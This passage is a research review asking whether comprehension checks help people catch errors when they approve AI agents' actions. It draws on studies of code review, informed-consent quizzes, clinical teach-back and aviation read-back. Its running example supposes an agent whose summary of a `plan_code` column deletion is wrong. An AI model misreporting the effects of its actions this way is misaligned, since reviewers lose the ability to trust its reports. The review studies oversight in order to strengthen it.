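Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks. Each participant solved one task unaided, solved another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the remaining one. The researchers didn't mention that a comprehension test would follow. They then planted errors in the code, such as changing a plus to a minus or reversing a condition, and asked participants to find them. Each participant's own two solutions had four errors each, and the code for the remaining task, which the participant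 hadn't seen before, had five.

| Code | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error found | Marks that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 2.4% |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds | 3.4% |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | 12.7% |

The researchers assigned tasks to conditions partly at random, so how participants had worked on the code plausibly caused these differences. The gap between self-written and AI-assisted code was small. Participants found about 3.5 of four errors in the code they wrote themselves and about 3.2 in the AI-assisted code, and the difference in time was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.043$).

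None of the percentages estimates $d$, because Oertel and colleagues measured comprehension by whether participants found errors. They had no separate score for understanding, so we can't tell from the study how often someone who understood the code missed an error. Memory also helped participants find errors. They said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own work and 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted code. A reviewer of an agent's command usually has no earlier, correct version to remember.

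Reviewing the unseen code is the closest match to approving an agent's work. Participants found two-thirds of the errors in it, but they knew it contained errors, had nothing else to do and spent more than four minutes looking. One in eight of their marks was wrong, so looking harder for problems can also mean finding some that don't exist.

*From Review to Reuse* measured understanding and detection separately. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed completed runs in 46 sessions. In half the sessions they had a chat interface with the prompt, a progress list and the results. In the other half they also had a diagram of the agent's steps, which they could open to inspect each step's inputs and outputs.

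With the diagram, participants answered 82% of questions about the agent's process correctly, compared with 57% without it. They correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 15 of 23 sessions, compared with 7 of 23. The diagram therefore improved both comprehension and validation, but the researchers did not test whether the participants who understood the process better were also the ones who judged the outcome correctly. The diagram might have exposed some errors directly, without improving participants' wider understanding. Participants answered the process questions after giving their verdicts, so the questions could not have influenced those verdicts.

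The results for each error are more informative than the averages, despite the tiny numbers.

| What went wrong | Correct judgments with chat only | Correct judgments with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
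| The agent added customer reviews that were already recorded | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The diagram helped most with the swapped articles, because the arrows showed the mistake. It helped little with the fictional place, since a person could understand every step of the screening process and still not know that the place was invented. This suggests that $d$ has no single value. Understanding reveals a hazard when it covers the part that went wrong, so a question about an agent's steps would be a poor check on facts inside its files. For the duplicated reviews, the diagram showed that the agent had read the old reviews and never used them, but most participants did not notice the missing connection.

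How participants used the information mattered at least as much. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions where they compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, and in 5 of the 23 sessions where they didn't. This is a correlation, since participants chose how to review and the more careful or skilled ones may have chosen to compare. Still, the result supports asking questions that can't be answered from one source. For example, to answer "Does the number of rows in the spreadsheet match the number of new reviews?", the reviewer has to open two files.

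Every run in the study contained an error, so the study could not measure how often reviewers wrongly refuse, and some of the improvement with the diagram could reflect greater suspicion.

### What working with AI does to the reviewer's knowledge

How a reviewer normally works affects how much knowledge they bring to the check. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to do two short tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which the developers had not used before. The assistant could write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, covering debugging, code reading and concepts.

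The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations ($p = 0.010$). The AI group was not significantly faster. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the gap was largest on debugging questions. Debugging is the skill a reviewer most needs to notice that something is wrong. If the result also holds for agents, people who delegate more will have a lower $d$ for the same question, and probably a lower $b$.

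Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six patterns of use. Those who handed the coding over to the AI averaged 39%, while those who had it generate code and then worked to understand the result averaged 86%. The second group did voluntarily what a comprehension check would make people do. But participants chose their own pattern, and with about 26 people across six patterns, each had only a handful. The high scorers may have done well because they were curious or experienced developers, and forcing someone who delegates the coding to answer questions might not produce the same result.

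Other experiments show that assistance does not always lower understanding. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were mainly among people who had asked for explanations, although this too was a comparison between self-selected groups. In a different set of trials with 1,222 participants, assistance harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who requested solutions instead of hints.

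Completing a programming task is a poor sign that the developer has understood the code. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar application of about 3,800 lines, first without GitHub Copilot (an AI programming assistant) and then with it. On average, the students passed 7.2 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it, but they scored 48% on comprehension with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution and scored poorly on comprehension. On average, the students who understood more returned 10.8 times to look at code they had written, and the rest returned 2.3 times. This correlation doesn't show that checking the code improves understanding, because better programmers may check their code more and also understand it better.

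### Whether people can judge their own understanding

If reviewers knew when they didn't understand an action, an "I'm not sure" button could replace many checks, but the evidence that they know this is mixed. Oertel and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding of their own solutions before searching them for errors. A rating one point higher on a five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per error found, so the ratings were informative. But 18 of 33 participants gave their self-written and AI-assisted code the same rating, even though the group as a whole was slower with the AI-assisted code.

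With only the chat interface, users in *From Review to Reuse* rated their understanding at 3.88 out of 5 but judged the agent's work correctly less than a third of the time. One participant accepted a faulty CV screening because the spreadsheet had three entries for three CVs and one was marked as a fit. Someone who checks that kind of evidence may feel they have understood enough.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* studied effort, which people can misjudge separately from comprehension. Twenty students read short Java programs with and without an AI chatbot while a device on the arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds. They pressed a button each time they felt it, and slower presses indicated a heavier mental load. With AI, their reactions were 11.2% slower, but they did not rate the work as significantly harder. Their reactions were still 6.9% slower during the quiz, when they no longer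 had the AI.

Comprehension scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. Students got every question right on about half the tasks, so the quiz could hardly have detected a benefit or a loss. Students did not rate their own understanding, so the study cannot show that they were overconfident. It does give designers a reason not to judge a check's burden by asking reviewers whether it felt tiring. About a quarter of the students relied on the chatbot's explanations instead of reading the code, and people who do this could still pass an easy check.

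### Whether the reviewer refuses

The assumed value of $s$, 0.9, is the highest in the model, and these studies provide almost no evidence for it. Their participants had no deadline and no colleague waiting for the change, so they lost nothing by pointing out an error.

Ten participants in Oertel and colleagues' interviews admitted to checking AI-generated code only superficially. One had stopped checking when the tests passed and said, "That's a problem for my future self." A reviewer with that attitude might answer the billing question correctly and still approve the deletion, particularly if someone else has to send out the invoices. More questions would not change that decision, but requiring approval from the team that runs the billing program might.

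## Trials of comprehension tests in informed consent

Studies of software reviewers provide little evidence about whether people who understand a problem go on to refuse. Medical trials are a natural place to look for it, because medicine has tested people's understanding before they sign consent forms since at least the early 1980s. Patients sign these forms before surgery, and volunteers sign them before joining a clinical trial. Both are supposed to give informed consent, which means agreeing after learning the purpose, risks and alternatives. But the medical news site MDedge points out that a signed form is evidence of a patient's consent, not of their understanding.

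Many people who sign consent forms don't adequately understand what they are agreeing to. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) cites a review of research from 1961 to 2006 in which 54% of patients and research participants adequately understood the aim of a study, 50% its risks and 44% their ability to withdraw. This is partly because of the forms, which *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) describes as long, legalistic and written at an 11th-grade reading level.

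Asking people whether they understood doesn't show that they did. In *Broad consent in the emergency department*, 95.1% of patients said they generally understood a form made up of several separate permissions, but for each permission, between 9.8% and 16.4% gave an answer that didn't match what they had signed. Usually, they had agreed to the permission but no longer reported having done so. By 2011, quizzing volunteers during consent had become common enough that *Are there adverse consequences of quizzing during informed consent for HIV research?* (Sugarman, Corneli and colleagues, 2011) examined whether the quizzes themselves caused problems.

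### How the tests work

The simplest procedure is a quiz with corrected feedback. A staff member goes through the consent information, stops to ask a question about it and supplies the right answer. In a trial included in Nishimura's review, Eyler and colleagues tried two versions with psychiatric patients. In one, staff gave the answer right after asking the question. In the other, they waited for the patient to attempt an answer first, so only this version tested the patient's understanding.

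Other researchers repeat the test until the person passes. Rebecca Sudore and colleagues describe this "teach-to-goal" approach in *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* (2006). They used it with 204 people aged 50 or older who were joining a study of advance directives, the forms in which people state their wishes for future medical care. According to UCSF's *Low literacy increases risk of death and misunderstanding of medical consent forms* (2006), staff read aloud a consent form written at a sixth-grade level, in English or Spanish, while the volunteer followed the text. They stopped often to ask whether everything was clear, then asked seven true-or-false questions. If a volunteer missed any, staff reread the relevant sections and asked the missed questions again, for up to six passes. Only 28% of the volunteers got everything right on the first pass, but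 80% had done so after the second and 98% by the end.

Repeat-back is the version of teach-back that surgeons use for informed consent before an operation. Prochazka, Fink and colleagues define it in *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent* as asking patients to repeat the key elements of the consent in their own words.

The Harvard Personal Genome Project requires applicants to pass a comprehension test before they can take part. It publishes volunteers' genomes and health data without promising anonymity, so a volunteer who misunderstands the terms could lose privacy that is hard to regain. Ball, Bobe and colleagues (2014), in *Harvard Personal Genome Project*, explain that applicants receive a study guide and then take an online exam divided into modules. They must repeat each module until every answer is correct. *An unbiased index to quantify participant's phenotypic contribution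 to an open-access cohort* says that they can do this as many times as they want and that the purpose of the quiz is to educate them.

### What the randomized trials found

In Flory and Emanuel's 2004 review of this research, longer discussions and tests with feedback had the most positive results but the fewest studies. When Nishimura and colleagues updated the review, they kept only one of its test-and-feedback studies because the others were not properly randomized. In a common design, only people who fail the first test take a second. This leaves no comparable group without feedback, and some people who failed through bad luck would score higher the second time even without it.

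That left three comparisons. The table also includes the repeat-back trial that Fink and colleagues reported in *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010).

| Trial | Procedure | People | Average score without it | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taub and Baker, elderly volunteers | Repeat the quiz, up to three times, after any wrong answer | 100 | 69% | 89% |
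| Eyler and colleagues, psychiatric patients | Staff ask a question and give the answer at once | 24 | 57% | 68% (not significant) |
| Eyler and colleagues, psychiatric patients | Staff ask, wait for an answer, then give the correct one | 32 | 57% | 67% (not significant) |
| Fink and colleagues, surgical patients | Repeat-back | 575 | 68.2% | 71.4% |

Eyler's trial showed gains of 10 or 11 points, but with only 24 and 32 people, these could be due to chance.

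Taub and Baker's gain of 20 points is by far the largest, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because the score came from the same quiz that their volunteers repeated. A person who has just learned that the answer to the fourth question is "twelve weeks" can get that question right the next time without understanding what twelve weeks of treatment would involve.

Fink's trial is the most informative of the four comparisons because it was much bigger and used a separate test. The researchers recruited patients scheduled for elective surgery at seven Veterans Affairs medical centers. All of them went through the hospitals' usual computer-based consent, and half also had a repeat-back module. Everyone then answered a questionnaire about their own procedure. It covered much the same material that the repeat-back group had been asked to repeat, but that group had not rehearsed the questionnaire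 itself.

The difference was 3.2 percentage points ($p = 0.03$), or about a third of a question on a ten-question test. The $p$-value and the sample size imply an advantage of roughly 0.18 standard deviations, well under half of the average testing effect in laboratory studies. The difference was larger for patients having surgery to clear an artery in the neck (73.4% against 67.7%). Repeat-back added 2.6 minutes to each consent, so an extra correct answer on a ten-question test would have taken about eight minutes of the provider's time. Providers were neutral or slightly favorable about repeat-back.

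Even this small gain may come from extra time with a clinician rather than from repeating the information. The repeat-back group got 2.6 more minutes than the other group, and longer discussion can help by itself. It significantly improved understanding in three of the six extended-discussion trials in Nishimura's review. To isolate the effect of asking patients to repeat the information, a trial would have to give both groups the same amount of time.

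Rewriting the form can also improve understanding. Across 11 studies, clearer or simpler forms improved scores by an average of 1.73 standard deviations, far more than any test described above. Most of that improvement came from simulations, in which people imagined joining a study and scores rose by an average of 2.23 standard deviations. In the three studies where people were deciding about a real study, the average improvement was 0.57, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 1.19. Experiments on permission prompts usually simulate the decision too, so their effects may also shrink when reviewers have real work to finish.

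### Whether a pass reflects understanding

The 98% in Sudore's study may overstate understanding because the format made the test easy to pass. The questions were true-or-false, and staff repeated only the ones a person had missed, so someone who had answered "true" could work out that the answer was "false". Staff reread the relevant section before repeating a question, and many people probably learned from it. The study can't show how many, because it had no comparison group and no later test with different questions.

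People score lower on questions that require an inference. The questionnaire in *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* had eleven factual questions and one that asked people to draw a conclusion from what they had learned. Participants answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly, but only about 35% got the inferential one right. The figures were nearly the same whether participants had watched a video or read a form. A single question is weak evidence, since it may have been badly worded. But almost everyone would have passed a consent quiz that had only the factual questions.

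Quizzes can also understate what people know. In *Incorporating a quiz into informed consent processes*, Molyneux, Gikonyo and colleagues (2007) studied a quiz given to 189 caretakers in Kenya, nearly all mothers, who had just agreed to enroll their children in a malaria vaccine trial. Only 35% correctly answered the question about what the research was for, but later group discussions and answers to other questions showed that many more knew it was a trial. The researchers attributed the low score mainly to the question and how interviewers asked it. Some mothers may also have said "don't know" in protest, or to see whether the interviewer's explanation would match what the vaccine team had told them.

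Researchers still lack a standard way to tell these cases apart. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 studies and found only three instruments with strong evidence that they measured understanding reliably and validly, and the most widely used questionnaire was not among them.

Testing people some weeks later is a stricter measure because they have had time to forget a memorized answer. The results are mixed. Taub and Baker's repeated quiz had no significant effect on retention, despite the 20-point gain on the day. An earlier trial by Taub and colleagues, which included corrected feedback, did improve retention. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* lists a study in which patients having spinal surgery took a knowledge test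 with feedback after their routine preoperative education. They did better on knowledge tests at admission, at discharge and six months after the operation.

Repeating the quiz doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. In *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants*, volunteers in a three-year trial in Botswana answered the same 20 questions at enrollment and again at intervals. They got better at questions about giving urine and blood samples, which they had experienced by then. But the odds of correctly answering whether the study was about preventing tuberculosis in people with HIV, which was its purpose, had fallen by 60% at the second quiz and by about 70% at the third. The largest decline from enrollment was on a question about placebos.

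### Whether anyone decided differently

If half of signers misunderstand the risks and a test corrects some of them, a few might change their minds. Very few researchers have checked whether this happens. Most measure knowledge, and sometimes how people felt about the process. For example, *Enhancing Informed Consent* (Jamal, Samnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the effects of video and computer-based consent on knowledge, satisfaction and anxiety. Fink's trial found that the quality of decision making was rated similarly with and without repeat-back, but those ratings don't show how many people canceled their surgery. The patients were also already scheduled for surgery, so most had presumably made up their minds.

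The recent trial reported in *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* came closer by measuring both consent rates and comprehension. But its comprehension results come from 884 people who had already agreed to take part, so they can't show whether the people who declined had understood the study better or worse. Among those who agreed, comprehension was about equally high with plain text and with three kinds of added video.

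Nishimura and colleagues tracked enrollment where there was a real study to join. Interventions of every type left enrollment unchanged or raised it, except in a 1986 trial by Simes and colleagues, where it fell after physicians told cancer patients everything about the study. The review presents this as reassurance for researchers who worry about losing volunteers. It can equally mean that the extra knowledge seldom mattered to the decision. Many patients may join because they trust the doctor who recommends the study, and Nishimura and colleagues think this trust could matter more to some people than the information.

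Information can sometimes change people's decisions. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarizes a 1998 review by Edwards and colleagues of 14 studies, in which consent rates tended to be lower when people were given more information and more time to reflect. This evidence doesn't show that testing people's comprehension would have the same effect.

Of 2,294 Personal Genome Project accounts opened between June 2012 and December 2013, 1,143 led to enrollment and 674 got no further than the exam. Among those who passed the exam, 90% signed the consent form. These figures imply that about 1,270 people passed, or roughly 65% of those who reached the exam.

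Ball and colleagues suggest that many of the people who dropped out during enrollment had realized they didn't want to volunteer. If so, the exam worked as intended, by showing people what they were about to agree to. But the 674 could also include people who understood the risks but got bored with the modules, and people who wanted to join but couldn't pass. About 130 people passed and then didn't sign. They are more likely to have made an informed refusal, although some may have just closed the browser.

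Fewer than 1% of those who enrolled later withdrew, and nobody did so after outside researchers used the project's data to show how participants could be re-identified. Ball and colleagues take this to show that participants had correctly understood how public their data would be. The low withdrawal rate is consistent with that, but it is also what one would expect from enthusiasts who were determined to publish their genomes before they saw any exam questions. Of the nine people who gave a reason for withdrawing, five mentioned privacy concerns that had developed after they enrolled, which the exam evidently hadn't prevented.

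In a Kenyan vaccine trial, a quiz did apparently lead someone to reverse a decision, but a refusal that follows a comprehension test is not necessarily better informed. One mother became increasingly agitated as the questions went on, withdrew from the trial and demanded her child's blood sample back so that nobody could use it for "devil-worshipping". Rumors about blood sampling were already widespread, and other mothers said the questions had heightened their fears. Some mothers, however, said the quiz had helped them understand the trial or decide about it, and the incident prompted the researchers to hold public meetings where they showed how the laboratory processed blood.

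None of the randomized trials shows that a comprehension test made people decide differently about joining a study or having an operation. Even if a trial found a change, it would be hard to interpret, because two people who understand an operation equally well can reasonably make opposite choices. A drop in enrollment could mean that the test had informed people, frightened them or worn them out.

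### The people a pass mark excludes

A pass mark may also be unfair, because some groups fail more often than others. In Sudore's study, people with lower literacy and Black participants needed to go through the form more times, even after the researchers adjusted for education, age and other differences. Sudore speculated that the racial difference might come from distrust of medical research after the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers withheld syphilis treatment from Black men for decades. If so, scores could partly reflect distrust of the people asking the questions.

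These people lose out when failing means exclusion. *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans* describes a later trial that used the same approach and excluded anyone who could not pass after three attempts. Under that rule, Sudore's original study would have turned away between 2% of its volunteers, the share who never passed, and 20%, the share who had still not passed after two attempts. Exclusion can also deprive people of care. Children in the Kenyan trial received careful monitoring and free treatment, and one participant in a group discussion worried about the families who had left because of a misunderstanding: "it didn't help them because they ran away!"

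Exams can also intimidate people. *Managing Ethical Challenges to Mental Health Research in Post‐Conflict Settings* rejects an exam for people in emergencies because it could disempower them, and prefers asking them to explain in their own words what they have understood. Molyneux and colleagues advise against using quiz scores alone to decide who may join a trial.

*Comprehension during informed consent in a less-developed country* (Fitzgerald, Marotte et al., 2002) describes a study of HIV transmission in Haiti that required volunteers to score at least 12 of 15 points on an oral exam before they could enroll. The first 15 people had one meeting with a physician, and 3 of them passed. The next 30 had three meetings with a counselor, and 24 passed. According to Mantell, who covered the study for the news site SciDev.Net, the counselor was a Haitian social worker who used visual props to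 explain the main points.

The two groups were different people, and Fitzgerald's team did not assign them at random. The counseling also differed from the physician's meeting in several ways, so nobody can tell whether the extra time, the props or the counselor made the difference. Still, a rise from 20% to 80% is too large to put down to chance, and the first group was probably capable of understanding the form. The exam didn't teach the second group anything before they took it, but it did show that the usual explanation had failed, which an ordinary signature would have hidden.

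A test can therefore widen access or restrict it, depending on what happens after someone fails. Sudore's staff went back to the section that the person had misunderstood. In *Optimizing the HIV/AIDS informed consent process in India*, women needed six of eight correct answers before they could consent to HIV screening, and the counselor could clear up anything they had missed before they signed. These corrections matter because one of the eight questions was whether they could refuse screening, so a woman could pass while believing that she had to agree.

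More explanation takes staff time, which is presumably why some researchers limit it. But the limit is a choice about resources, so failing under it doesn't show that a person is unable to understand. A 2025 protocol, *Engaging English- and Spanish-speaking older adults with and without possible cognitive impairment*, still has staff repeat the explanation until the person understands.

### What carries over to agent approvals

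The lesson from Haiti applies almost directly. If a reviewer can't say which programs read `plan_code`, asking the same question again will mostly teach them the expected answer. Showing them the query log or bringing in someone from the billing team would be more useful. The Indian pass mark is also a warning. A reviewer who correctly identifies the table, the column and the database but is wrong about whether the data can be recovered scores three out of four, but should not approve the deletion.

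In consent tests, unlike many checks on agents, someone already knows the right answers. The research team wrote the study's protocol, and the surgeon knows what the operation involves. The test measures how much of a broadly accurate explanation the patient has understood. An agent's summary may be wrong, as it is about `plan_code`, and even the good results from consent research don't show that a test helps anyone discover that an explanation is false.

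Most people consent to surgery only a few times in their lives, and a 2.6-minute check is trivial compared with the operation. A reviewer with 200 permission prompts a day would spend nearly nine hours on checks of that length, so they would have to be reserved for the riskiest few prompts. Frequent checks also give reviewers practice at passing them, which a patient facing one operation doesn't get.

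The fairness objection is weaker for approvals of agent actions. Turning away a volunteer takes away a choice about their own body or data that nobody else can make for them. A reviewer who fails a check on a database command can hand the decision to a colleague, unless they work alone, and loses little more than some time and perhaps feels some embarrassment.

Researchers usually can't call a patient's choice a mistake, because consent is a decision about oneself and a patient may have personal reasons for accepting a serious risk. Approving the `plan_code` deletion, however, is a mistake by any standard the company would recognize. Researchers can therefore plant errors and compare how often reviewers approve them with and without a comprehension check. This would directly measure the check's effect on decisions, which forty years of consent research has mostly not done.

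## Teach-back and read-back: having the listener repeat the message

Most consent trials measured only test scores. Ordinary medical care is a better place to see whether restating information changes what people do, because researchers can measure whether patients who misunderstand a prescription take the wrong dose at home. Misunderstanding is common there. According to *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, between 41% and 78% of patients leave emergency departments with gaps in their understanding, and most of them don't know it.

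### A medication example

In *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*, a clinician recalls a man with diabetes who was taking the drug glipizide. His blood sugar was too high, so the clinician asked him to add a second drug, metformin. Three months later his blood sugar was still too high. He had taken the metformin but stopped the glipizide because he thought the new drug replaced it.

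With teach-back, the clinician might have explained the change and then asked the man to describe in his own words which pills he would take the next day. If he mentioned only metformin at breakfast and dinner, the clinician could have asked about the glipizide and learned that he planned to stop taking it. The clinician would then have explained more plainly that he needed both drugs and asked him again which pills he would take, repeating the cycle until he left nothing out.

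The clinician has to ask what the patient will do. If the clinician had only asked the man to repeat the instruction, he could have repeated "add metformin twice a day" word for word, and he would still have stopped taking the glipizide.

The failed restatement also exposes a flaw in the explanation, since the clinician never told him to keep taking glipizide. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) describes teach-back as a way to evaluate how clearly the professional communicated, not a test of the listener's memory. The result can be an unpleasant surprise for the professional. In *Enhancing communication skills for telehealth*, a nurse on an Australian helpline wrote of one caller, "oh my goodness she could not recall one word I said!"

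In the example, the second explanation helps the man, and the restatement only shows that he needs it. Few studies separate the effect of the restatement from that of the correction. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs*, physicians corrected misunderstandings on the spot but didn't record how many they found. In Eyler's small consent trial, people scored about the same whether staff gave the answer at once or let them try first, which hints that most of the benefit comes from the correction. If so, a comprehension check that only marks answers right or wrong would lose much of that benefit.

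### Recall, behavior and health

*Closing the loop* (Schillinger, Piette and colleagues, 2003), the study that did most to suggest a health benefit, was observational. The researchers recorded visits between 38 physicians and 74 patients who had diabetes and low health literacy. Physicians checked whether patients had taken in new information in only 12 of 61 visits. Patients whose physicians checked were much more likely to have an HbA1c (a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months) no higher than the group's average of 8.6%. The adjusted odds ratio was 15, with a 95% interval from 2 to 111.

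For a patient with a 50% chance of being under that line, an odds ratio of 15 would raise the chance to 94%. The interval is wide, from 67% to 99%, as one would expect from only 12 visits. The effect also seems too large to come from one question. Physicians may check more often with patients who are already engaged in their treatment, or physicians who check may be better in other ways. A more practical finding is that visits with a check were no longer than the others, as Schillinger reports in UCSF's *Simple Communication Technique Could Help Diabetes Patients* (2003).

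Griffey and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of teach-back on comprehension of discharge instructions and satisfaction*, ruled out those explanations with a randomized trial of 408 emergency patients with limited health literacy. All of them received standard discharge instructions, and about half also had teach-back. The teach-back group better understood their medications (p < 0.02), self-care (p < 0.03) and follow-up (p < 0.001). They were no more satisfied, and they did not feel that they understood more, so asking them how well they understood would not have revealed the improvement.

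Griffey's trial is one of 20 studies reviewed in *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020), which found positive results in 19 of them. The evidence is less uniform than that count suggests. Only nine of the studies were randomized, and the reviewers rated four of the 20 strong, nine moderate and seven weak. They also list two results from a helpline trial as improvements, although both had p-values of 0.06. One of the strong studies reported that women with breast cancer were happier after eight to eleven self-management classes of up to two hours each, but that much time with an instructor could plausibly have made them happier even without teach-back.

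The review's 20 studies measured very different outcomes, from recall to hospital readmission. In October 2026, Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomized trials involving people who care for children, and those trials also measured very different outcomes. Slater's study in the table comes from the earlier review, and the rest come from the later one.

| Outcome | Study | With teach-back | Without | Main weakness |
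|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of discharge instructions | Slater, 209 emergency patients | 82.1% | 70.0% | Not randomized |
| Parent knows a safe dose two to three days later | Li, 149 parents | 71% | 45% | Lost 47% of one group and 25% of the other |
| Any dosing error at home | Carroll, 198 caregivers | 30.4% | 54.2% | Teach-back was part of a package |
| Child's daily medicine not given as prescribed | Yin, 245 caregivers | 9.3% | 38.0% | Teach-back was part of a package |
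| Child's HbA1c after three months | Zelhagh, 60 children | 5.60% | 7.84% | Multimedia lessons did equally well |

#### Recall

Teach-back usually improves recall on the day, but the gain may not last. In a diabetes study by Kandula and colleagues, people who had teach-back after a video lesson remembered more right afterward than people who only watched the video, but two weeks later they did not. In Li's study, the difference was still there after two or three days, but 31 of the 66 parents in the teach-back group were missing by then. If every missing parent in both groups had got the dose wrong, 38% of the teach-back group and 34% of the comparison group would have got it right.

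The newest meta-analysis, by Vick and colleagues (2026), is less favorable to teach-back than the 2020 review. It pooled randomized trials in adult patients and their care partners. According to Şenol and colleagues' summary, it found no consistent effect on knowledge, but people became more confident and kept to healthy behaviors better. The certainty of the evidence was low to very low. If teach-back worked mainly by informing people, it would be odd for it to change behavior without improving knowledge. Perhaps the extra attention motivates people, or the knowledge tests covered the wrong things.

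#### Behavior

The best evidence concerns parents measuring liquid medicine. Carroll's team observed the doses that caregivers measured at home about two days after leaving the hospital. Errors of any size fell from 54.2% with standard counseling to 30.4% with the new approach. Most were small, though, since the average dose was off by 3.3% and 1.0%, respectively. Yin counted only errors of more than 20%. Among caregivers giving a daily medicine, 47.8% of the comparison group and 5.4% of the intervention group made such errors. Şenol and colleagues rate the evidence on dosing as moderate certainty, the highest rating they gave any outcome.

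Neither trial shows what teach-back contributed, because both programs also gave caregivers picture-based instructions and a demonstration of the dose, and Yin's included a standard measuring device. A caregiver with a correctly marked syringe may measure the right dose without teach-back. A trial by Chen and colleagues comes closest to isolating teach-back, because all 85 caregivers saw the same visual aid on how much fluoride toothpaste to use, and only some had to teach it back. Those who did were slightly closer to the right amount, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). The surgical repeat-back trial, which also gave both groups the same basic explanation, found only a small gain in knowledge.

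#### Health

Evidence on health outcomes is weaker still. Two heart failure studies in the 2020 review reported fewer hospital readmissions, but neither was randomized and the reviewers rated both weak. In one, the 30-day rate fell from 18% to 13%, but the study had 23 patients, so 13% is three people. The other reported a 12% drop one year after a hospital trained its nurses, posted reminders and put a teach-back champion on each ward, but much else may have changed there in that time. An older review, *The effectiveness of the teach back method on adherence*, called the trend in readmissions positive but inconsistent.

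In Zelhagh's study, HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, fell by about 2.9 percentage points after a few short teach-back lessons. That drop is implausibly large, and Şenol and colleagues doubt that education alone could explain it. HbA1c fell just as far among children who had multimedia lessons without teach-back. In a larger asthma trial of 398 preschool children, the odds of hospitalization were 64% lower, but the program combined home visits, phone calls and lessons at preschool.

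Across the nine trials, Şenol and colleagues made 14 assessments of bias. None came out as low risk, and five came out as high.

### How often clinicians do it

Clinicians use teach-back much less than they think. Feinberg, Ogrodnick and colleagues (2019), in *Perception Versus Reality*, asked 16 medical residents how often they used it and then recorded 80 of their visits. By the researchers' estimate, the residents believed they used it 60% of the time, but they used it in only two of the recorded visits (2.5%). After a one-hour class, they used it in 41 of 78 visits, though six residents still never did. Everyday use is probably lower than this post-class rate, because the residents knew about the recordings and had just taken the class.

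Other self-reports deserve the same suspicion. In *The effect of nurse health literacy interventions on patient health literacy scores*, nurses ticked teach-back on their own checklists for 79% of appointments, but no one observed the appointments. Knowing how to use teach-back also doesn't ensure that clinicians use it. In *Improving Patient Health Literacy During Telehealth Visits Through Remote Teach-Back Methods Training*, 9 of 12 residents asked for a restatement during a practice simulation, but none of the eight who answered a follow-up survey said they did so in most of their remote visits.

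*Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice* reports that clinicians sometimes felt insecure using teach-back because it seemed unnatural. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* covers seven studies of teach-back and reports better comprehension and recall but lower satisfaction. Patients in one study found it condescending.

Teach-back also requires explaining again and rechecking when a patient can't restate the information, but only one of the eight residents in the telehealth survey regularly did this. Feinberg's residents rarely had occasion to, because all but two patients gave an acceptable answer. The other two said "I'm good" and "Everything is good", the kind of reply that teach-back is meant to get past. Many patients normally leave with gaps in their understanding, so the near-perfect pass rate suggests that some questions were too easy. For example,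 a patient could answer one resident's question, "can you basically tell me what the plan is?", while misunderstanding a dose.

None of the 20 studies in the 2020 review assessed whether clinicians carried out teach-back as designed. A weak result could therefore mean that teach-back doesn't work or that clinicians seldom did it. Software can ask the question at every risky approval, without the awkwardness a person might feel. It would be much harder to automate spotting what is missing from a reviewer's answer and explaining it differently.

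### Read-back in aviation and laboratories

Read-back is a narrower technique in which the listener repeats the message exactly. Pilots read instructions back to air traffic controllers, who listen for mistakes. This works well for altitudes and radio frequencies because each has one right value, which the controller knows. The pilot doesn't have to understand why the controller chose that altitude.

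Read-back fails when nobody notices an error in it. AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* gives the example of a controller who tells a pilot to descend to 4,000 feet. The pilot replies "3000", the controller misses it, and the pilot descends into the path of another aircraft. US rules make the controller responsible for catching the error. But a controller who has just said 4,000 expects to hear 4,000, and nearly every read-back is correct, so attention can easily lapse, as it can during a long run of harmless permission prompts. Controllers also have to work fast. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that at five US approach control facilities, a new aircraft called about every minute, and each exchanged around 13 messages before moving on to the next controller.
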